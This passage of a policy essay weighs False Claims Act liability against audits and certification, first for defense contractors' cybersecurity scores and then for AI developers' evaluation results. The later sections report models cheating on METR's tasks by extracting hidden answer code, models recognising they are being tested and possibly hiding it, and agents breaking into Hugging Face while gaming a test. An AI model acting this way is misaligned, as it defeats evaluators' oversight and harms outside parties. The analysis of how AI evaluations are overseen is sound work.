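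Certification can also fail because the assessors may be unqualified. In a 2025 audit, the DoD Office of Inspector General found that the department had no quality assurance process to verify that only qualified assessment firms were authorized. Even a good assessor sees a network for only a few days and with the company's cooperation, whereas an employee sees it every day and can report what the company would have hidden. The Act therefore covers the whole period of a contract, unlike a certificate.

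The suspension of CMMC's second phase is a small test of what companies do when the outside check disappears but liability remains. In Redspin's summer 2026 survey, reported by MeriTalk, 20.3% of respondents had paused their spending on certification and another 3.1% had reduced it. But for each type of security technology or work in the survey, 75.4% to 84.4% reported no change in spending. This is mildly encouraging for supporters of liability, but the evidence is very early and comes from a firm that sells assessments, and companies may have kept spending because they expect the requirement to return.

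The case for relying on liability alone is quite good for a large contractor. It faces settlements in the millions, has many employees who could report it, and may lose business worth far more than it saves on security.

### The case against liability alone

Liability acts after the fact, and the Pentagon can't recover a stolen drawing by winning a lawsuit. LOGZONE's score stayed wrong for more than two years before the government assessed the company, and the alleged failures continued for another year. Requiring a certificate before awarding a contract would at least have revealed the problem before the Navy shared its information.

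The Act also has no effect on honest mistakes, which leave the Army's drawings as exposed as a lie would. An outside assessor could find such a mistake even if the shop believed its score was accurate. Small companies without security specialists probably make many of these mistakes, so a good number of scores would be inaccurate even if the Act deterred all fraud.

Fear of liability may even discourage companies from finding their mistakes. The Pentagon offers contractors free help, including assessments of their networks. In GovExec's *Contractors’ Reluctance to Work With the Pentagon on Cybersecurity Is Leaving Vulnerabilities* (2022), senior official David McKeown said that only around 1% of contractors accepted any of it, and suggested that they feared the consequences if others learned that their networks were "abysmal". GAO counted about 1,600 companies using the National Security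 Agency's free services in August 2025, still less than 1% of the industry. Some companies may not know about the help, but those that expect a bad assessment have a legal reason not to ask for one.

Robert Metzger, a lawyer who has advised the Pentagon on supply-chain security, told README that the Act is "not a good tool" for enforcing cybersecurity standards. He objected that it encourages whistleblowers who have a financial motive. The motive matters less than he suggests, because it doesn't change whether a score is false. His broader worry, that using the Act this way has "dysfunctional consequences", seems better founded. The Act might deter careful owners from signing an affirmation about 110 partly ambiguous requirements, but not those who sign without reading them.

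Relying on liability alone is also unfair to honest contractors unless it catches most of the dishonest ones. Kelly Fletcher, then a senior Pentagon technology official, said in 2022 that companies that comply were competing against companies that do not. If the machine shop spends $200,000 on security and a rival reports the same score without spending anything, the rival can offer the Army cheaper brackets for years. A settlement long afterwards does not restore the contracts the shop lost.

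These objections are much more serious for small suppliers than for large contractors, and small suppliers make up most of the industry. Liability alone seems unlikely to keep their scores accurate. They don't necessarily all need full certification, though, because there are cheaper ways to raise the chance of catching inaccurate scores.

### What a few government audits add

The LOGZONE case began with a government assessment, not a whistleblower. Sidley's *DOJ Reaches $507,144 Settlement with Defense Contractor, Signals Increased FCA Scrutiny* notes that the Justice Department was willing to act even though the sum was relatively small. A whistleblower's usual share of 15% to 25% would have been only about $76,000 to $127,000 before legal fees.

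An audit can reach the companies that whistleblower suits are most likely to miss. It also shows other small contractors that a false score can be discovered even if no employee reports it.

The number of audits needed depends on the penalty. Suppose the government chose companies at random, and every company it caught misreporting had to pay. To give a company a 39% chance of being caught within six years, the government would have to audit about 8% of companies each year, or 6,400 of the 80,000 that hold CUI. DIBCAC did roughly 100 audits a year in its early period, although it planned to expand its staff to about 150, up from 50 a few years earlier. For a company that would save $200,000 but pay $13 million if caught, about 200 random audits a year would be enough.

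The 6,400 audits would be a large programme, but certifying 40,000 companies would require about 13,000 outside assessments a year, more than twice as many. The government could reduce the number of audits further by raising the penalty for small companies, though many could not pay much more. It could also start with short document reviews. LOGZONE's score of -170 came from such a review, which suggests that the worst false scores are fairly easy to find.

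If audits are used this way, contractors may come to see every assessor as a potential witness, share less and improve more slowly. Ellis said in 2022 that DIBCAC's assessments were "not meant as a threat", and that it would anonymize the results unless it came across fraud. One company had since raised its score from near -200 to a positive two-digit number. The department could limit this risk by giving a company a short period to correct its score before an audit begins, with reduced penalties for any errors it reports.

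Random selection would also provide the missing evidence on how accurate self-reported scores are. If DIBCAC had chosen its first 300 companies at random and compared each company's reported score with DIBCAC's own, it could have estimated the share of badly wrong scores to within about six percentage points.

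## Which AI developers' statements the Act can reach

The False Claims Act reaches an AI developer's false evaluation result only if the result is connected to a claim for federal money, so publishing it on the company's website is not enough. An evaluation result is a developer's reported finding about what a model can do or tends to do, such as how often it answers wrongly or whether it could help someone break into a computer network. Whether a result is connected to a claim depends largely on what agencies ask for when they buy AI.

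### What agencies ask AI vendors to report

The White House budget office issued the main guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which tells agencies what to obtain when they buy a large language model, the kind of AI behind most chatbots. It carries out an executive order requiring the models agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies must request several documents, including a model, system or data card, in which the developer summarizes how it built and tested the product, often with test scores. For some uses, an agency may also ask for the results and methods of the vendor's own bias tests, and for its scores on honesty and accuracy.

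Hickok (2026) criticizes the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves. An official who receives a model card relies on the vendor's own account, much as one who looks up a machine shop's assessment score relies on the shop's.

Agencies should also label the relevant requirements as material to eligibility and payment. Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause* warns that this phrase could trigger liability under the Act for every noncompliant invoice. The label would help the government, but it isn't decisive under *Escobar*. Its stated purpose is the fairly narrow one of letting an agency terminate the contract of a vendor that refuses to correct a problem. A defence lawyer could argue that an agency willing to wait for a correction would also have been willing to pay.

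The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that agencies across the government can use, put its own clause into effect on 19 October 2026. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), the clause applies only if the government is buying a product in which a language model is a "material feature" and government data enters or leaves the model. A contractor that uses a chatbot only for back-office work is generally exempt.

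GSA weakened the duty of accuracy before finalizing the clause. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) explains that the June draft required contractors to "ensure" that their models followed the principles of truthfulness and neutrality. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the final version requires only "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritize accuracy and objectivity. A single untruthful answer might have breached the contract under the draft. Under the final version, the government would have to show what the developer failed to do, which is closer to its case against Penn State over inadequate plans for fixing security gaps.

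The duties after a contract begins are more specific. A contractor has seven days to report a material change that materially increases bias, weakens the model's safeguards or makes it less truthful. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* adds that a contractor must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours of gaining "actual knowledge" of it. Actual knowledge is narrower than knowledge under the Act. A contractor that avoids testing its model may never gain it, and its silence would then not breach this reporting duty.

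The government can run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness and safety. It can also ask for the contractor's documentation and testing methods for the principles of truthfulness and neutrality, according to FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’*. Like a DIBCAC assessment, a government test could show that a vendor's reported score was wrong, but only if an agency decides to run one.

Some agencies ask for more. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) directs officials to include minimum accuracy thresholds and mandatory bias testing in contract documents, and requires validation tests before a system goes into operation. The policy does not yet cover the management and operating contracts under which outside organisations run most of the department's national laboratories.

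Vought's guidance applies to the military departments but exempts national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or to control weapons. It would therefore cover an Army office's chatbot but not a model that selects targets. The best-known dispute over the Pentagon's own AI terms was with Anthropic, about how the Pentagon could use a model. According to Mondaq, the Pentagon demanded that the company accept "any lawful use", and the government designated it a supply chain risk when it refused.

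AI developers that handle CUI under a defense contract have the same duties under clause 7012 as any other contractor. The first case under the Act against a leading AI developer could easily be about its network security rather than its models.

### Which developers sell to the government

In July 2025, the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The next month, GSA added products from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*. By March 2026, the government had removed Anthropic from the catalogue after what Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) calls a "very public breakup".

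A listing in the catalogue only lets agencies buy from a company. There is no claim until an agency orders something and the company, or a reseller, asks to be paid.

The Act's deterrent effect can depend heavily on the contract price. In 2025, OpenAI offered agencies a year of ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 each. If it had won such an order with a knowingly false evaluation result, the government's loss on the purchase would have been at most $1, and triple damages at most $3. The penalty for the single false claim would have been at least $14,308. At that price, the Act would have done little to deter a large developer, however many employees came to rely on the model.

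### A result written into a contract

Suppose the Army buys a model that reads inspection reports and flags defective brackets. The contract requires the model to catch at least 95% of the defects in an agreed test. The developer reports 96% and sends an invoice, but the model caught 88%. The reported 96% is an express false statement, much like a false assessment score.

Most disputes would probably be harder than this, because a score depends on how someone runs the test. The developer might give the model five attempts at each report and count it as correct if any attempt succeeds. It might also have trained the model on the test reports, so the model had effectively seen the answers. In both cases the model did score 96%, but the Army would learn little about how well it handles new reports. If the contract specified one attempt and unseen reports, the score would be false as a statement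 about that test. If it specified neither, the government would have to argue that the score was a misleading half-truth.

Luck can also produce a misleading score. A model that catches 93% of defects on average would pass a test of 200 defective brackets about one time in six. If the developer ran five tests on fresh sets of reports and submitted only the best result, its chance of passing would be about 60%. The submitted score would be genuine, but the Army would probably trust it less if it knew about the other four tests.

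AI may also make it harder to prove knowledge. Fina and Suzor (2025), in *Federal AI Contracts and the New Era of False Claims Act Enforcement*, point out that developers often can't see how a model reaches its outputs, and could argue that they did not know about a bias or error that emerged by itself. This defence is good for a flaw that nobody tested for but much weaker for a false evaluation result, because a developer can know that its model missed 12% of the defects without knowing why.

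If a bug in the scoring software counted missed defects as caught, the wrong score would be an honest mistake. The developer would be in a worse position under the Act if an engineer had reported the bug to the people who sent the score to the Army.

Fina and Suzor also argue that materiality will be hard to prove, because agencies knowingly accept some uncertainty when they buy AI. In this contract, the Army accepted a model that misses up to 5% of defects, but not one that misses 12%, and the threshold is good evidence that the difference matters to it. A true score of 94.8% would be a closer case, since officials might have accepted it or asked for a small improvement. The developer's best evidence would be that the Army had run its own test, found that the model caught only 88%, and kept paying in full.

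The loss would be somewhat easier to estimate than in a cybersecurity case. A model that misses more defects is a worse product, and the Army could calculate what it spent on inspectors to find the defects the model missed.

The evidence might disappear, however, because a developer may have replaced the model by the time anyone sues. Fina and Suzor also expect fights over trade secrets when whistleblowers ask for training data and test records. The GSA clause helps a little. According to MeriTalk, if a system works through intermediate steps, a summary of the steps it records must be available to the government, although the summary does not have to explain the model's internal reasoning. Such records could show what the system did for an agency, but probably not how the developer had tested it earlier.

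An accurate result can also become outdated. If a developer correctly reports a 96% detection rate in March and an update in September reduces it to 88%, the March report does not become false. Under the GSA clause, though, the developer would have seven days to report a change that materially degrades performance. If it knew about the change and kept billing without reporting it, the government could argue that its later invoices falsely implied that it had complied.

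### A result that helped to win the contract

Even if the Army's contract sets no accuracy threshold, a false score could have decided who won it. Suppose one developer reports 96% accuracy in its model card when the true figure is 88%, and a competitor truthfully reports 94%. Vought's guidance allows an agency to use such disclosures to compare offers if the agency lists relevant factors in the solicitation. If the Army chose the first developer because of its score, the government could claim fraudulent inducement.

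A developer that discovered the error in its score a month after winning the contract did not win by fraud, but if it kept repeating the old score, it would be making a statement it knew was false.

Materiality depends more on the kind of result. Model cards from leading developers often report whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Agencies must request the cards, but under Vought's guidance the purpose is to judge whether the model is truthful and neutral. An official choosing a model to summarize benefit applications may never read the section on biological weapons. The government could argue that a reasonable official would not want to buy from a developer that hid a dangerous capability, but it would need some evidence that such results affect purchases.

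The connection is closer when a safety result describes a risk to the buyer. An agency that plans to let a model operate its computers would want to know whether the model ignored its instructions during testing. If the developer hid this, the agency could plausibly say it would have bought a different model or kept this one off its network. The Act therefore seems better suited to false claims about accuracy and reliability than to those about dangers to the public, even if both are in the same document.

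### A developer's claim passed on by a reseller

Agencies often buy AI through a reseller or a company that builds the model into its own software. Suppose a small software company sells the Army its inspection product, which runs on a large developer's model, and copies the developer's false score of 96% into its bid.

The software company has made a false statement, but it probably hasn't acted knowingly if it had no reason to doubt the score. That would change if its own trial had found a detection rate of 88%. Under the GSA clause, contractors remain responsible for meeting the requirements even when they don't control the underlying model, according to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). That responsibility is contractual, so a reseller could breach its contract because of a developer's mistake without owing anything under the Act.

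The developer may be liable even though it never dealt with the Army. O'Melveny's *False Claims Act Enforcement Risks for Companies Using AI* (2026) notes that a developer could face liability for causing a false claim if it sells to contractors and knows that government requirements apply to its product. The supplier of falsely marked electron tubes in *Bornstein* was liable in the same way. A claim would be easy to bring against a developer that gave the software company a false score for use in the Army bid. A developer that had only posted the score on its website could argue that it did not foresee a federal sale, though this would be difficult to argue if it advertised to government contractors.

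If the developer had reported 88% and the software company changed it to 96%, only the software company would be responsible for the false statement.

GSA's June draft of its AI contract clause would have required a contractor to obtain an attestation from the model's developer that the developer had implemented the clause's requirements, according to Mondaq's *GSA Seeks Comment On Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). A knowingly false attestation would have given the government a specific statement to challenge. Legal 500 reports that under the final clause, attestations are one way for a contractor to show that it has vetted its subcontractors, and they concern the subcontractors' ability to handle government data. A contractor could therefore collect one from every supplier without learning whether the model's evaluation results are accurate.

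### A public report that no agency relied on

The Act would not apply if a developer knowingly published a false safety result for a model that it sells only to private companies, none of which uses it for federal work, because nobody would have asked for federal money. This would be true even if falsity and knowledge were easy to prove and the result mattered a great deal to the public.

A false result for a model that the developer uses only internally also creates no claim for money. This gap is large because a developer can test and use its most capable model for months before selling it to anyone. Sending the false result to a government testing body would not create one either, although a different federal statute makes it a crime to lie knowingly and willfully to the government about a material fact.

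The Act can reach a public model card that it did not cover at publication. When a developer offers the model to an agency, the card is one of the documents the agency must request. If the developer attaches the card to a bid, a false result in it could become part of a fraud case. The developer would have to know at that point that the result was false, and the agency would have to be an actual or likely user of the information.

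### Suits that lawyers expect

No public suit or settlement under the Act appears to have depended on an AI developer's evaluation result, though some suits may already be under seal. In March 2026, O'Melveny described suits over the capabilities of AI products as still to come. It expects the Justice Department and whistleblowers to adapt existing theories, such as failure to deliver what a contract specified, and thinks health care may be an early target. An AI tool that adds unsupported diagnoses to medical records could directly increase what Medicare pays, so that falsehood would be much easier to connect to a claim than one in a model card.

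More money is at stake than a few years ago. Fina and Suzor report that the potential value of federal AI contracts rose from about $356 million to $4.6 billion between fiscal 2022 and 2023. Their firm could represent whistleblowers and O'Melveny defends companies against them, so both firms have an interest in the subject. Their forecasts agree, but neither shows how a court would treat a disputed test score.

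### Other laws against false statements

Several other laws can punish a developer for a false statement, including some that need no federal payment.

| Law | Who can bring a case | Maximum penalty | Protection for insiders | Payment for insiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False Claims Act | Justice Department or a relator | Triple the loss plus $28,619 per claim | Yes | Usually 15% to 30% of the recovery |
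| California's SB 53 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | Yes, for certain safety staff | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Only under general state law | No |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes | No |
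| Federal Trade Commission Act | Federal Trade Commission | Usually no fine for a first violation; $53,088 for each violation of an order | None specific to the law | No |
| Federal securities law | Securities and Exchange Commission, Justice Department or investors | Criminal fine of $25 million for a company; civil liability can be higher | Yes, mainly for reports to the Commission | 10% to 30% if penalties exceed $1 million |

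SB 53 comes closest to covering a false published safety report. Since January 2026, it has prohibited developers of the models trained with the most computing power from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. The fines apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Catastrophic risks include helping someone make a biological weapon and causing mass casualties through an autonomous cyberattack. The law would therefore cover false statements about test results for these risks, which an agency buying a chatbot might ignore, but not about the detection rate for defective brackets.

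A developer can also violate California's law with a less culpable state of mind than the False Claims Act requires. The state's law exempts a statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that honestly overlooked an obvious bug might not be liable under the False Claims Act, which requires more than negligence, but might still violate California's law because its statement was unreasonable.

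A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, so a fine of that size is unlikely by itself to deter it from hiding a result that would delay an important product. Bad publicity or several violations could raise the cost.

New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties on large developers, and even its higher fine for repeat violations is small for them. In both states, only the attorney general can sue, so an employee with good evidence has to persuade that office to act. Both laws also face federal opposition. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

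The European Union can impose much larger fines. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models that intentionally or negligently give it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request. A fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would be €600 million for a developer with €20 billion in turnover. A false claim in a blog post would not be enough by itself, but a developer that repeated the claim in its answer to the Commission could be fined even if it had sold nothing to a government.

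### Deceiving customers and investors

The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead their customers, and it has brought a case over something close to an evaluation result. In 2025, it accused Workado of advertising a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, when independent testing had found it was 53% accurate on general content. The company had to stop making accuracy claims without reliable evidence, but it did not pay a fine.

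Texas settled a similar dispute in 2024 under its own consumer-protection law. Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals a tool for summarizing patients' records, had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The state's attorney general alleged that the company's figures were probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but agreed to disclose how it defined and calculated them.

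These cases suggest that officials can apply ordinary deception law to a measured error rate without a special AI statute. Consumer-protection law also generally does not require proof that the developer intended to deceive. Its main limit is that the statement has to matter to customers. A customer might buy a coding assistant for its accuracy but ignore a finding about biological weapons.

Securities law applies if a false result misleads investors, including those in private companies. In 2025, prosecutors and the Securities and Exchange Commission accused the founder of Nate, a private shopping-app company, of telling investors that AI completed its purchases automatically. They alleged that the true automation rate was effectively zero and that workers, many in the Philippines, completed the purchases by hand. The company had raised more than $40 million.

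An AI developer could face a similar case if it inflated an evaluation result while raising money. The government or the investors would have to show that the developer acted intentionally or recklessly, and that the result was important to a reasonable investor. A capability score that seemed to put the company ahead of its competitors would probably be important enough, and so might a hidden safety problem serious enough to delay a product or lead to a large fine.

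### Protection for insiders at AI companies

Of the laws in the table, only the False Claims Act and securities law offer rewards to insiders who report violations. An employee who knows that a developer has hidden a dangerous result therefore has a financial reason to find out whether the company left it out of what it told a federal agency or investors. If the company left it out only of a public safety report, the employee may have some legal protection but could not receive a reward.

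Whistleblower protection also varies. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if they report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A salesperson who discovers a false result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The EU extends its existing whistleblower protections to people who report violations of its AI Act.

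Confidentiality agreements may discourage employees from using even the laws that pay whistleblowers. In 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to give up their right to whistleblower awards. The Commission's rules prohibit companies from using such agreements to stop people from reporting violations of securities law.

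Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties, and members of the House introduced a companion bill. The Senate bill went to the committee responsible for labor, and Congress did not pass it that year. It would protect current and former workers who report AI security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law involving AI, or a company's failure to respond to a substantial danger from AI. A worker who suffered retaliation could get their job back and receive double back pay. The bill would cover an employee who reported a serious danger that a developer had described falsely in a public report, even if the government had never bought the model, but it would not give the employee a share of any penalty.

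## Whether fraud liability can replace upfront checks of AI evaluations

The Trump administration has repeatedly rejected calls for broad federal AI legislation. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that a White House task force is considering whether existing liability laws could hold AI companies accountable. If those laws were strong enough, the government might be able to rely on a developer's evaluation results without having anyone check them first.

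The False Claims Act covers only results connected to a federal payment, so assume for now that there is such a payment, or that Congress has passed a broader law of the same kind. The argument for replacing upfront checks with liability then has five premises:

1. An evaluation result is either true or false.
2. If it is false, someone at the developer knows.
3. That person will report it.
4. The penalty is large enough to deter the developer, and the developer can pay it.
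5. Any harm from a false result can wait for a lawsuit.

### One model and three results

An assessor can find out in an afternoon whether the machine shop encrypts its laptops, but many questions about AI models have no yes-or-no answer that an assessor could find so quickly.

In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

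GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in METR's tests. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of setup, and its estimate for the model depended on how it scored the cheating attempts.

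| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same attempts by one model. METR did not consider any of them a robust measurement.

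Suppose OpenAI had run this test itself and told an agency that the time horizon was 11.3 hours, counting cheating as failure. A whistleblower who thought 270 hours was more realistic would only have a disagreement about method. Under the Eleventh Circuit's approach in *AseraCare*, a reasonable disagreement doesn't make a judgment false. The government would have a much better case if the company had said it counted cheating as failure when it had counted it as success. It might also have a case if the company had reported a number without mentioning the cheating, because that could be a misleading half-truth.

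A court can decide whether a developer described its test truthfully, even if nobody knows how capable the model is. But an official deciding whether the model is dangerous mainly needs to know how capable it is.

METR's outside check did not produce a definite number either, but METR gave all three estimates and explained why they differed. It also used other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI, to conclude that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art. A developer could report its own results as openly, but it would have a reason to pick the most convenient figure.

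Wording can cause similar problems. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a public report from August 2026 in which Anthropic claimed that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In a private version, the company's central estimate was just below a twofold speedup. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

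According to Brinsa, the public wording was firmer than the private wording. The public version would still be hard to prove false in court, because the company's best estimate was below two. An outside reader with access to both versions could point out the difference without proving that anyone lied.

### Errors that nobody knows about

A developer can report a seriously misleading result that everyone in the company believes. This matters most in tests for dangerous abilities, because the usual errors make a model look less capable than it is.

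One cause is weak elicitation, meaning the testers did too little to draw out what the model can do. Suppose a developer tests whether its model can break into computer networks. The developer gives the model one attempt at each of 50 tasks, with no way to run code, and the model succeeds at 2. A criminal who later lets the same model run code, read the error messages and try again might get it to succeed at 20. The developer's figure of 2 out of 50 would be accurate for the test it ran but would greatly understate the danger.

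The software around a model can have a similar effect. OpenAI says this software, which it calls the "harness", can change how a model uses tools, keeps track of information or recovers from mistakes. METR believes the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of a task can also influence how often a model cheats. Two honest teams could therefore get quite different results from the same model.

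Another cause is evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is probably in a test and may behave well only for that reason. According to Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, developers have reported that several models, including Meta's Muse Spark, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and two versions of Anthropic's Opus, speculated during evaluations that they were being tested.

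Evaluators found those cases by reading the models' written reasoning. Apollo expects more capable models to be better at concealing their awareness, so this method may become less reliable. The speculation means evaluators have to consider whether a model changed its behaviour, but it doesn't prove that the model did.

METR found it partly reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because OpenAI had detected the misbehaviour and shared information about it. If later models show much less misbehaviour, METR might become more concerned, since those models may have learned to evade detection. The developer of such a model could honestly report a big improvement without knowing whether the model had become safer or only better at hiding its misbehaviour.

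The False Claims Act would punish none of this, because it does not cover honest mistakes or negligence. It could cover a manager who kept using a test to get a reassuring figure after an engineer said the test was too weak. But testers can nearly always try harder, so if someone later gets the model to do more, that is only weak evidence that the developer knew its test was inadequate.

An outside tester can also elicit a model's abilities poorly or fail to notice that the model recognises a test. But a second team with its own methods might find an error that nobody at the developer suspects. A fraud lawsuit is very unlikely to uncover such an error, because there is no fraud to report.

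### Rewards and penalties

A leading AI developer probably has many employees who know how an important test went, and in that respect it resembles a large defense contractor more than a machine shop with one technician. Several of them could report a false result, and some would do so without a reward because they worry about the danger. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that a new Illinois law protects such employees and gives them confidential ways to report their concerns.

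The Act's reward would be an unreliable motive because it depends on what the government paid, not on how dangerous the model is. If a developer used a false result to sell an agency a year of access for $1, even a 30% share of the largest possible judgment would be less than $8,600. If the developer instead sold the government $200 million of services, and the falsehood reduced their value by 5%, a settlement at double the loss would be $20 million, and an 18% share would be $3.6 million.

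An employee who owns shares in the developer could lose the value of those shares, as well as their salary, by reporting fraud. For some employees, the shares might be worth more than the whistleblower reward.

Even a large penalty might not deter the developer. Suppose an honest result would delay a product and cost the developer $500 million in profit. The $20 million settlement would be worth paying even if the developer were certain of being caught. If a court held that all $200 million of services were worthless, triple damages would be $600 million. That would deter the developer only if the chance of being caught were above about 83%.

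A leading developer could pay $600 million, but it might not be able to pay for the damage from a large cyberattack or epidemic that its model had helped to cause. This is one of Shavell's reasons for not relying on liability alone.

### Years in court and months between models

Whistleblowers in the cybersecurity cases waited from just under two years to almost seven years for a settlement. AI developers replace their models much faster. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training in July, August to September, and September to October 2026. Even a developer that finished only one model every two months would finish 18 more during a three-year lawsuit.

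The pace may also be increasing. METR studied Anthropic's internal research for 11 weeks and estimated that the company's benchmark scores had been growing 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). A judgment about a model from three years earlier could still punish the developer, but it would be little help to anyone deciding whether to use its current model.

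An outside reviewer can get an error corrected much sooner. METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, published its assessment that May, and expected the company to revise the public version. MORSECORP, by comparison, left its false score in the Pentagon's database for eleven months after a consultant had calculated the correct one, and no outsider read both numbers.

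The government learns of a whistleblower's allegation as soon as the suit begins, and an agency could then stop using the model or ask questions about it. However, the Act provides for damages and penalties, not for an order to withdraw a model. Other customers would not know about the allegation while the suit remained under seal.

Whether this delay is acceptable depends on the harm. If a false accuracy score leads the Army to buy software that misses defective brackets, a later payment can cover most of the cost of inspecting them again. If a model helps someone start an epidemic, a later payment can't undo the harm. Liability could plausibly replace upfront checks of specific accuracy claims when the main risk is wasted government money, but it is a poor replacement for checks on dangerous abilities.

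Upfront checks can also come too late if they begin just before a model's release. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that OpenAI's internal AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught this incident because the problem arose much earlier in development.

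### What an outside tester can miss

Liability can expose a suppressed result that outside testing might miss. Suppose the developer in the hacking example ran a second, stronger test, in which the model succeeded at 20 of the 50 tasks, but showed a visiting tester only the first result. The tester might run a similarly weak test and confirm the figure of 2. But the engineer who ran the stronger test can describe it to the Justice Department, which can demand the records.

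Outside testers depend on what the developer lets them see and publish. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's post about the evaluation. METR said the review had not changed its conclusions, and that the two had informally agreed to limit the review to confidential information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

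Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and disclose that redactions existed. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. A court could order a developer to give the other side such evidence, though it might also keep the evidence from the public.

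Liability also costs an honest company little unless someone sues or investigates it. This was a good argument for sparing a five-person machine shop a $200,000 certification, but it is much weaker for the largest AI developers. A $10 million audit would cost 2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year, and the leading developers earn many times that amount. A small developer, though, could find the same audit unaffordable. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns against making assessments so expensive that smaller firms cannot take part. Her firm sells AI assessments, so she has an interest in how the market develops, although this warning doesn't obviously serve that interest.

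Outside assessors can also have conflicts of interest. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. Anthropic is paying one of its evaluators, Accenture, directly, and the two companies run a joint business group. Tom's Guide describes an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that nobody should assess a developer from the inside while doing other significant business with it. Accenture may do careful work, but a reader would have more reason to trust a favourable report from a firm with less business at stake.

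There may also be too few assessors. METR has six people working inside Anthropic. Jacob Krell, a director at the security firm Suzu Labs, said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", although he would rather have them there than not. The six assessors would have to read risk reviews, training documents and incident reports while designing their own tests. They could still find a serious problem, but finding none would be little evidence about the material they had no time to read.

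These are strong reasons to keep liability alongside outside checks but weaker reasons to drop the checks, because insiders can't report an error that none of them has noticed. The Act could in principle also deter an assessor from knowingly approving a false result, though the ILC Dover suit ended without testing this.

### The Illinois audit law

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). It requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. DLA Piper (2026) calls it the only AI law in the United States with such a requirement, and notes that the auditor must have suitable experience and get access to all necessary materials.

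Illinois's frontier AI safety law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its audit requirement does not begin until 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). A developer could finish several more models before the law requires an audit of any of them.

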